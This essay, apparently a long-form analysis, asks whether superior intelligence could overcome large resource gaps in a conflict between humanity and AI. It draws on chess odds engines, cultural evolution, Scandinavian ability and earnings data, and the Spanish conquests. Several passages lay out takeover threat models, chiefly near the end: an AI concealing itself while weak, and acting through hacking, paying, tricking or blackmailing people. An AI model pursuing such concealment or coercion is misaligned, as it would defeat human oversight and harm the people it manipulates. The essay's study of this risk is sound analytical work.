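With an extra queen, titotal kept his pieces protected and exchanged pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so he began with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once the bishops and knights were gone, he would have 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. He was in effect playing the opening with equal material, and Stockfish had usually won back most of his lead by the time the rook came into play. He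 also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

A player who scores 90 per cent against an opponent is about 380 points stronger by the Elo formula. If ten games are a large enough sample, the extra queen made titotal as hard to beat as a player rated about 3,930.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight hardly mattered, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal points out that an amateur with an extra queen can expect to win. He concludes that for any level of intelligence, some gap in resources is too big to overcome, so a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might defeat a much more intelligent one that doesn't.

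In chess the general conclusion holds, since a bare king can never give checkmate. But the experiment is a poor guide to how large the gap has to be, because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent were equally good.

### Playing the opponent

A post on the chess site Lichess, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem. Someone who picks at random, with equal chances of rock, paper and scissors, can't be exploited, but wins no more often than they lose, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent, though it would lose to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors.

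Suppose an engine that is a queen down can choose between two moves. A quiet move saves the game 5 per cent of the time. A trap wins if the opponent misses it and loses at once if not. An engine that evaluates each move against the best reply scores the trap at zero and plays the quiet move. But if human opponents miss such traps 30 per cent of the time, the trap works six times as often.

Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that take this kind of chance. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and one of the people who train the networks, describes the work. The volunteers train a strong existing network further on 100,000 to 500,000 games in which one side starts a piece down against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns odds play for one side and human play for the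 other. During its search, it can look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. Leela avoids exchanges, even if this means retreating a knight to a worse square, and steers towards pawn structures that few people have played.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that ordinary search undoes some of this. An engine like Leela looks ahead by building a tree of moves and replies, and spends more of its effort on the ones that turn out well for whoever is to move. The longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for the opponent, until it is preparing for answers that no human would give. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies normally up to a set limit. It then freezes the mix of replies found so far, mistakes included, and draws from that mix for the rest of the search, while the engine's own moves keep improving. He tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed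 opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela won less often when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. The extra searching made it much better once it used a realistic model of its opponent. Joshi reports that switching to this model gained the odds bots about 150 rating points against people online.

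### A rook down in Jerusalem

Odds training improved Leela's results against grandmasters. In March 2024 David Navara beat an ordinary version 7–3 at knight odds in fast games, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. After odds training, Leela beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 at the same handicap. But Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, won 4.5–3.5 in January 2025, when he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move.

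The best test at slow speeds took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*). Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and ran on two home computers, one of which played up to 12 games at once. In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook, and it won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five.

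That is 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent. Turning the Elo formula round gives the lead that this score implies:

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 155

Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,321 against opponents whose average rating was 2,166. The international chess federation, FIDE, requires players to perform at 2,300 over many games to earn the title of FIDE Master. Against the titled players alone, Leela performed at 2,417.

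Its wins came from deep complications, which masters can usually handle with enough time, and few came from an obvious blunder. The five people who beat it simplified into winning endgames. Stockfish later scored their accuracy in those wins at 97 per cent or higher, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. An extra rook is enough to win with correct play, but very few people play correctly for a whole game against an opponent that keeps the position complicated.

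### Three minutes or ninety

Leela is much harder to beat when people have to hurry. In 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. Its performance rating was 2,909, nearly 600 points above the Jerusalem figure. Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so the obvious explanation is that the blitz players had less time to think. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

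Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played three matches against the bots. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. In blitz he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

The queen-odds results also contradict an earlier prediction. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated the rating of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that inspired Leela, at about 3,500. Counting each pawn as 200 rating points, it predicted that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush it. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes an account of four three-minute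 games from July 2025 in which Leela, without its queen, beat Jaan Ehlvest 3–1. Ehlvest was rated 2,532 and had once been fifth in the world. He blamed the result mainly on moving faster than he needed to.

The prediction may well still be right for longer games. Kaufman, who is 78, says that at queen odds he generally loses to the bot at blitz but generally wins longer games. The prediction was based on the mistaken assumption that a pawn is worth the same number of rating points for all players and at all speeds of play.

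In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 blitz games against a bot that gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the outcome. At three minutes a game, or similar speeds, the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, which adds up to over a minute in an average win against the bot, because those wins took more than 70 moves. The bot's performance fell by more than a hundred rating points, though part of the drop probably came from its opponents' practice, because most of the slower games were against people who had already played it at the faster speeds. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

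Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that results at such speeds prove nothing because silly errors are too easy to make. In the same discussion, Kaufman (2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*) accepted that the bot would perform several hundred points lower in long games. He answered that few titled players will play long games for small prizes, and that cheating in them is harder to detect. Whittington's objection is fair as a point about how well a machine plays chess. But opponents outside chess often have to decide in a hurry too, and a machine that can make them go wrong under pressure has an advantage.

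### What a knight is worth

The value of a handicap also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes an older estimate by Kaufman of the ratings at which a player who gives a knight and a player who gets one should break even:

| Gives the knight | Gets the knight | Knight is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 points |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 points |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 points |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 points |

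Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points when the weaker player is an International Master, the title below grandmaster. Between average eight-year-olds, it may be worth 50. Beginners often lose pieces by accident, so starting with an extra knight makes little difference, while a master will usually keep the knight and know how to use it. As a child, titotal often lost to his father, a strong tournament player, even when his father played without a queen.

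After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that slow games against Leela would come out even for a human rated about 2,400 at rook odds, an International Master's level, and about 2,600 at knight odds, a strong grandmaster's. Both estimates rise by 100 points if the players have half as much time. He also argues that the usual values of 3 for a knight, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen apply to endgames. For pieces missing from the starting position, he puts a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. These values fit titotal's results better, because they put two bishops at 7, close to a queen and far above a rook.

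Leela, the best odds engine, can still lose if it gives away enough material. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025), a reader who had only ever played perhaps 15 normal games of chess reports beating Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader knew a little theory from books and used titotal's method of protecting pieces and trading them off. Gillen's graphs of Lichess results are biased towards Leela, because people who start to win tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many players also copy the bot's quick pace even though they have time to think.

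titotal's conclusion therefore survives, but the threshold has moved a long way. Playing at blitz speed, a person now needs to be close to an International Master to break even against Leela with an extra queen. At 1,100, titotal would be well over a thousand points short.

### What "smarter" means

Yudkowsky and Soares explain what it means to be smarter using chess odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that if Magnus Carlsen is smarter than you at chess, he can beat you despite starting with fewer pieces. The greater the difference in ability, the more pieces he has to give up to make the game roughly even. This avoids the circularity of defining intelligence as success, because it counts the player's resources separately. Outbidding everyone doesn't make a billionaire smarter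 by this standard, but someone who does equally well with a tenth of the money may be smarter.

The odds engines show that we can't say how much smarter one player is than another without knowing the handicap and the opponent. Joshi's search helps Leela most when it is far behind against a weaker player. When Leela plays itself with the opponent's replies frozen very early, it plays worse, because each side tries tricks that the other can refute. So one engine can be smarter than another when playing people a queen down, but less smart when playing engines at equal material.

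Yudkowsky and Soares also say that when a much stronger player such as Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, you look for what you have missed. They recommend the same respect for Stockfish, and they are right about nearly every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes an exception, in which White has extra pieces but no way through, and Black can move the king back and forth indefinitely. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

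Stockfish's rating is nevertheless about 3,700, over 800 points above the highest that any person has reached, which gives it an expected score of about 100 to 1 under the Elo formula. The post infers that an AI need not be better than people at everything to beat them in a fight for control of the future. This is clearly correct about chess, but a weakness matters if the other side can steer the game towards it. Benjamin won his first two games against Leela by blocking the position with symmetrical pawns, a structure that engines have long handled badly. When he couldn't get such positions, he mostly drew. He needed a grandmaster's skill, an extra knight and an hour on the clock to exploit this weakness, even though chess players had known about it for years.

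### Away from the board

None of these exchange rates applies directly to a conflict between people and an AI. titotal says his experiment reveals very little about what would count as an extra queen in such a conflict. A 30 per cent advantage was plenty for him, but human generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered.

The real world gives a better thinker several advantages that chess rules out. Chess players both see the whole board, can't invent new pieces during a game, and can gain material only by promoting a pawn. They also can't persuade the opponent's pieces to switch sides, and an engine that needs one second for a move must still wait while its opponent thinks. In the real world, an army can hide, a company can keep a secret, and people can invent tools such as bear spray. Someone with little money can earn more or persuade a rich person to help, and the faster side can act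 again without waiting for the slower one.

titotal grants most of this, but replies that the gap in resources could also be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and computers. It is hard, he writes, to outthink a missile that is heading for your servers at 800 km/h. A reader answers that noticing the AI is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a clever one would not reveal itself while it was weak. In chess, both players know when the game starts and who the opponent is. How much people's resources are worth depends partly on whether they know that they need to use them.

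Chess also gives the machine an advantage it might not have elsewhere, because the person plays alone. Kaufman withholds the prize from anyone he suspects of using an engine. With Stockfish choosing the moves, even titotal would almost certainly beat Leela when starting a rook up. In a real conflict, people could use their own AI systems if those were reliable and on their side, which is titotal's point about a weaker AI that cooperates.

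Leela has also had a lot of practice. Its networks learned from hundreds of thousands of odds games under the same rules used in their later games, and by December 2025 the bots had played over a million more on Lichess. An AI could learn a lot about human mistakes from human writing and practise small deceptions many times, but it could not fight a war against humanity 400,000 times to find out which traps people miss. Its first attempt would depend on a model of its opponents that it had never fully tested. In Joshi's experiment, a poor model of the opponent was enough to make more thinking harmful.

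## Whether intelligence explains who holds power among species and among people

Nobody can rerun history from a different starting position, as titotal did with Stockfish's chess games. But species have competed for hundreds of millions of years, and people for as long as they have existed, and both sides of the argument about AI cite the results. People who fear a superintelligence point out that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, while those who don't fear one point out that physicists seldom have power over politicians.

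### The animals without claws

In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes life before humans as an arms race that no species won. When one species grew a shell, another evolved to crack it, and each kept to its own niche. Early humans had neither shells nor claws, yet their descendants walked on the Moon. He credits one ability, intelligence, with wheat farming, aeroplanes and the end of smallpox. People often extend the comparison and say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees.

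*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, objects that this is a sample of one. Leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, which are presumably much cleverer, and chimpanzees haven't reshaped the forest to suit themselves. The post's author, who doesn't claim to be an expert, knows of no general rule that the cleverest animal in a place controls it. A single dividing line between humans and all other animals would fit the facts better. There may be another such line between people and a future AI, but the author has seen no reason to be 90 per cent sure of it.

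A reader of the post adds that chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are poor models of most conflicts. Stags often give way to a rival without fighting, because a fight could cripple both. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a rational opponent, whose best remaining move is to swerve. This tactic takes very little intelligence, though foreseeing it and refusing to play takes more.

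Another reader quotes a stronger objection from David Chapman's book *Better without AI*. For hundreds of thousands of years, Chapman writes, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from an increase in innate intelligence. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with brains much like ours lived without farms for at least 94 per cent of that time.

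Chapman overstates his case about the early period. Long before anyone farmed, people with fire, spears and warm clothing had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees stayed in African forests. But he is right about when the largest gains came. The settlers who wiped out California's grizzlies had roughly the same brains as people who had lost caves to bears.

### Starving where others grew fat

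The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the delay by culture, the skills and knowledge people learn from one another. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a magazine article that shares its title with Henrich's book, retells his best-known case. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them off King William Island, and Franklin and 128 officers and crew died, the last of them from starvation. Inuit had lived there comfortably for generations, and their name for a nearby bay, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". They knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water, build snow houses and heat them with seal-oil lamps. Franklin's men were mostly young and healthy, but they did not work out these skills in three years.

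Other Europeans managed better. John Ross and his nephew James Clark Ross had spent four winters in the same region from 1829, and most of their crew came home. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) compares the explorers' clothing, diet, shelter, transport and dealings with the Inuit. Nobody supposes the Rosses were much cleverer than Franklin. But they had far fewer men to feed, so Inuit skills might not have saved everyone on Franklin's ships.

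Henrich's book has a similar story from Australia. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek and began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha had ways of preparing it that reduced the danger. Burke and Wills did not use these methods, and eating the fern probably contributed to both their deaths. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

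Thinking for oneself can even do harm. In the Amazon, people scrape, grate, soak and boil manioc roots and then leave them for two days, which removes the cyanide. Holmes reports that few of them have ever seen cyanide poisoning, because everyone follows the custom. A clever newcomer might drop one step at a time and stop only when the food began to taste bitter. But according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, the amounts that do long-term damage are too small to taste. The newcomer would slowly poison the family, while a less clever neighbour who copied everyone else would stay well.

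According to Holmes, chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers on tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and quantity, but toddlers are far better at learning by watching others. Henrich concludes that a large, well-connected population invents more than a small one because its members have more people to copy. His example is Tasmania, where people gradually gave up bone tools, fishing and fitted clothes after rising seas cut the island off. He also suspects that Neanderthals, who were probably slightly cleverer than modern humans to judge by brain size, lost out because they lived in small, scattered groups. These two cases are weaker evidence than the explorers, because archaeologists still argue about why the Tasmanians stopped fishing, and no one can test how clever Neanderthals were.

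*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) gives firmer support from an experiment in which people and computer-controlled learners developed virtual artefacts. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and large populations with only partial contact between their members did best. But the participants' ability to reason also played an important part in producing the innovations that others copied.

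### Who can inherit a culture

Chapman and Henrich have shown that a good brain isn't enough, but they haven't shown that any brain will do. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son, and continued for nine months. Gua could take in very little of the human culture around her. She learned to obey many spoken requests but never said a word.

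The two explanations also overlap. Henrich argues that once people depended on tools and cooking, evolution favoured those who were better at learning such things, which made culture grow even faster. A reader of the forum post notes that early *Homo sapiens* already relied on learned ways of preparing food, so the ability to learn them existed well before farming. Learning from others is also a kind of learning, so the toddlers who copied better than the apes were more intelligent in one of the ways that matter most.

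A language model doesn't have to wait 200,000 years for knowledge to accumulate, because the human writing it learns from already contains the results. Its abilities, like ours, come largely from what others worked out before. Another reader of the post imagines someone training such a model in 1950 with today's code and computers. Without the internet to learn from, it might not have been able to do much.

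An AI doesn't inherit every human skill, since many were never written down. Franklin's ships carried well over a thousand books, but he still died in the Arctic. An AI can read how to leach manioc or build a snow house, but it would have to ask, watch or experiment to learn what the written account leaves out.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who doubts that AI will suddenly take over, thinks this shared inheritance undermines the comparison with apes. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he identifies two steps that separate modern people from chimpanzees: symbolic language, and technology that each generation builds on. He calls both zero-to-one steps. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once, and every later advance improves on what it already has. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's answer to the idea that future machines will baffle us as we baffle goldfish. Hanson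 argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and know a fair amount about minds in general.

This is a good reason to think that people will understand more about a superintelligence than chimpanzees understand about us. It is less reassuring about power, because one side can defeat another that understands it. Henrich's theory may be more worrying than the ape comparison. If size and contact make a population inventive, AI systems could have plenty of both. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, as a reader of the forum post notes, while a trained model can be copied a thousand times within hours. But Derex and Boyd's result suggests that copies of a single model that share everything may all get stuck on the same idea, and that a thousand people who rarely meet might do better.

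### Has intelligence run out of uses?

Dexterity made a great difference to our ancestors. Chimpanzees have thumbs but use them clumsily, while people can thread a needle. Yet a robot with a thousand perfectly dexterous hands wouldn't be very frightening, because human hands are already good enough for most jobs that need hands. Intelligence could be similar. A superintelligence is no better at noughts and crosses than a bright ten-year-old, who can force a draw every time. If people have already found most of what there is to gain from thinking, a far better thinker would gain little more.

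Vinding offers chess as evidence. He puts a beginner at about 300 rating points, Magnus Carlsen's record at 2,882 and the best possible player at around 3,600, which makes the gap between a beginner and Carlsen more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfection. But the chess engine Stockfish is already rated above 3,600. Ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable, but the ceiling plainly isn't well known. These ratings also come mostly from games that start level, which very strong players tend to draw. They didn't show that an engine could beat a grandmaster at blitz after starting without its queen. Leela's developers discovered this only by letting their engine start from worse positions.

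Dexterity isn't a very reassuring precedent either. Human hands stopped improving when more precision would still have been useful, and people went on to build machines that align the layers of a computer chip to within a few nanometres.

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding gives a more practical version of the saturation argument. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he says, our cars would go no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. Most engines and generators already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum physical efficiency, so nobody could double that more than a couple of times. He is right about tomorrow, but efficiency only limits how much work an engine gets from its fuel. People can still choose what to do with that work, and by the following year some of them would have thought of ways to avoid some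 car journeys.

Some Finnish figures suggest that the effect of intelligence on invention doesn't level off within the human range. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a study that linked patents to the tests that Finnish conscripts take. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. The figures don't show what happens above the highest score, and an inventor may have little power.

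### The physicists are not running the world

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. He cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he heads as legitimate, whether or not they believe he is the best strategist alive. Patel guesses that extreme power might be more closely related to height than to abstract intelligence. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. He adds that developers are making AI better at tasks like coding, and that skill at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

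Sweden has the data to test that guess. For decades its military examined nearly every man at about 18, measuring his reasoning and his height, and had a psychologist interview him about qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these records to the later careers of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. All three measurements helped predict who would become a chief executive. The interview score was the best predictor, followed by cognitive ability and then height, so Patel is wrong about height in Swedish business.

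He does better on the rest. The median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, was in the top 17 per cent of the population for cognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these men were in the top 5 per cent. When Adams and colleagues combined the three measurements, the median rose to the top 5 per cent. Even so, more than a hundred times as many male managers had a better combination but did not run a large company during those seven years. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that went with the job. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear necessary but not sufficient. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues also suspect that many very clever people don't think the money is worth the pressure and uncertainty of the job.

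Among the highest earners, cognitive ability may stop mattering. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the same kind of Swedish records for 59,000 men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

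In Keuschnigg and colleagues' data, men in the top 1 per cent of income have about the same average ability score as men at the 90th percentile. An imperfect correlation between ability and income could explain a modest average at the top, but not the similarity between the two groups. Suppose ability and income both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.4. The top 1 per cent of earners average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in income, so their ability should average 0.4 × 2.7, or about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. Men at the 90th percentile of income should average only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest that family background matters more at the top, along with early success that makes later success easier.

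Men in Finland show no such plateau. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, also using earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries' graphs look very similar. Above it, the average ability of Finnish men rises faster and faster with earnings. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings are on average at about the 60th percentile for ability, men at the 90th are at about the 68th, and men in the top 1 per cent are at the 80th. Terviö calls the paper a very preliminary draft and the difference between the countries a mystery. Until somebody explains that difference, the Swedish plateau is weak support for any general claim that greater intelligence eventually stops bringing higher earnings.

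The Swedish study also covered only cognitive skills, only men and only Sweden, as the University of Amsterdam (2023), where Bol works, acknowledges. Some commentary suggests it measured more. Fortune (2023) quotes its conclusion that people with extraordinary wages are no more "deserving" than people who earn half as much, but the men could differ in abilities that no reasoning test picks up.

Income is at best a rough guide to power, so politicians are a better test. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and four colleagues, 2017) covers every Swedish municipal politician and member of parliament, again using the military's tests for the men. Politicians were on average significantly cleverer than the people they represented and scored higher on leadership, even after the researchers allowed for family background. The gap in intelligence is moderate, though, and in the Swedish scores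 that Barak and Edelman cite, members of parliament score well below doctors. Linköping University (2023) reports that among prestigious occupations, including judges, professors and members of parliament, differences in prestige are unrelated to differences in ability.

Intelligence test scores predict income only loosely across many countries and decades. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time found that scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with income, compared with more than 0.5 with education. Scores therefore account for about 4 per cent of the variation in income.

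On the whole, this evidence supports Patel's claim about people. A reader on his blog shows the claim's limit fairly by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence seems to help someone become a candidate for power, but which candidate gains it then depends in large part on authority, temperament, connections and luck.

### What a correlation of 0.2 can't tell us

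A weak correlation within a narrow range is very little evidence about a comparison far outside it. For example, weight is a poor guide to which of two heavyweight boxers will win, but it is nearly the only thing that matters when a heavyweight fights a child.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose income depends on ability plus everything else, and the correlation is 0.2. "Everything else" then varies about 4.9 times as much as ability does. If two people differ by d standard deviations in ability, the cleverer one earns more with probability

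P = Φ(d / (4.9 × √2))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Advantage in ability | Chance of earning more |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 56% |
| 3 standard deviations | 67% |
| 20 standard deviations | 99.8% |

The first two rows describe people and agree with Patel. The third extrapolates from the same weak correlation to a level of ability nobody has ever had, and assumes that each extra unit of ability keeps adding as much as the one before. If extra ability stops helping at one standard deviation above the mean, as it appears to in Sweden, the third row is worthless. If it helps more and more, as it appears to in Finland, the true figure could be reached much sooner.

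There is no direct evidence about minds far more intelligent than any human, and studies of people can't supply it. Neither the data on Swedish chief executives nor the somewhat higher earnings of clever people can therefore show whether a superintelligence would have little power or would rule.

Another reason for caution is that the men in these studies had human bodies, needed sleep and could each be in only one place. A reader replying to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that people need power over others partly because they must combine abilities that different individuals have. An AI might have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's instincts, and thousands of copies of it might cooperate. If the copies share goals, this weakens Patel's claim about trust. It doesn't weaken his claim about authority, because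 the copies still wouldn't have a vote, a police force or a signature that a bank would honour.

### Clever nations

Patel thinks that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He relies on *Hive Mind* (2015), in which the economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average test score matters much more to its prosperity than a person's own score matters to theirs. Jones attributes this to side effects of intelligence, arguing that cleverer populations save more, cooperate better and can organise the enormous joint projects that produce semiconductors and space shuttles. Trevithick died poor, but Patel thinks that having many inventors like him helped Britain to build an empire.

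IQ can correlate more strongly with income across nations than across individuals even if one person's intelligence has no effect on anyone else's income. Suppose each IQ point adds €100 to a person's own yearly income, and luck varies with a standard deviation of €7,500. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, worth €1,500, so the correlation between IQ and income within a town is about 0.2. Now take two towns of 10,000 people whose average IQs differ by ten points. Luck mostly averages out over so many people, so the town with the higher average is almost certain to be richer, by roughly €1,000 a head. Across a set of such towns, the correlation between average IQ and average income would be close to 1. To show that intelligence has side effects on other people's incomes, Jones needs each point to be worth more money between countries than within them.

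He does argue that each point is worth more between countries, but the national scores are unreliable. Most come from collections begun by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who used small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and filled gaps with figures from neighbouring ones. Critics object most to the scores for sub-Saharan Africa, where Lynn left out many studies with higher results. A test that assumes years of schooling also measures something different in places where few children have had that schooling.

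Even with perfect data, wealth could be raising test scores rather than the other way round. Rich countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, all of which raise scores. In many industrial countries, average scores rose by around three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genes to explain. Scores and incomes may also raise each other, and other causes, such as stable government, could raise both. There are no IQ scores for the British or their rivals in 1800, so test results can't show whether intelligence explains Britain's empire.

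Jones may still be right that people gain from having clever neighbours, as Henrich's account of culture would lead us to expect. But we can't tell from Jones's data how much of a country's power comes from the quality of its people's thinking and how much from its schools, laws and inherited machines. This matters for Patel's own forecast that automated firms will outcompete everyone else and no lone machine will need to outwit humanity.

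### A hundred and sixty-eight men

Two Spanish conquests look like victories of tiny forces over far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and in 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of millions. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men to the Inca town of Cajamarca. While the emperor Atahualpa's army camped nearby, they ambushed him in the main square, killed thousands of his followers and took him prisoner.

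Nothing suggests that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had other advantages, and historians can partly separate the effects of these by looking at cases where one was missing.

Steel, horses and guns were not enough for Cortés to defeat the Aztecs. In June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men, who had all their weapons with them. Smallpox made a large difference to what followed. It reached the city later that year and killed many people, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards had not planned the epidemic and did not understand it. When Cortés came back to besiege the city, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other places with their own grievances against the Aztecs. Calling the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory with Spanish help would be nearly as accurate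 as calling it a Spanish victory.

Pizarro also arrived at a lucky time. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war, after an epidemic had probably killed their father. Huáscar's supporters had little reason to defend Atahualpa, and several peoples under Inca rule later gave the Spaniards fighters and supplies.

Knowledge and planning did matter. Cortés learned from his interpreter Malintzin who hated the Aztecs, and used that knowledge. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized Moctezuma, the ruler of Tenochtitlan, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard of it. These were differences in information and experience between equally intelligent people. The conquests also count against the more comforting reading of Vinding's argument. The Aztecs and Incas had language, cities, armies and centuries of accumulated technology, so there was no zero-to-one step between them and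 the Spaniards. A difference of degree, combined with disease and local allies, was enough for the Spaniards to conquer them.

A lesser-known battle comes closer to isolating the effect of one man's cunning. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to Mexico with a much larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés. Both sides had the same weapons and diseases and served the same king. Cortés first sent gold to some of Narváez's men, then attacked at night in the rain and captured him. Most of the defeated army then joined Cortés. Unlike a chess player, who can't use the pieces he captures, Cortés had used his judgement to add his enemy's resources to his own.

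We remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, but similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Narváez marched about 300 men inland through Florida with horses and steel weapons. He found no empire to seize and made enemies of the people he met. His men eventually ate their horses. Four of the 300 reached Mexico eight years later, after living among the peoples of the Gulf coast and learning from them how to survive.

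## How a system without a body can act on the physical world

The survivors of Narváez's expedition could learn skills from the peoples of the Gulf coast and use them with their own hands. An AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers on a computer. It outputs text or commands, which have physical effects only if something else responds to them, such as another computer, a person, a robot or a laboratory instrument.

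*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that lacking a body doesn't limit an AI much. An AI on the internet can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do, and it can pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to do the rest. The page compares it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But those bosses had usually built their empires before they went to prison, so people outside already feared them or worked for them. A new AI system would first have to find such people.

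### Other computers

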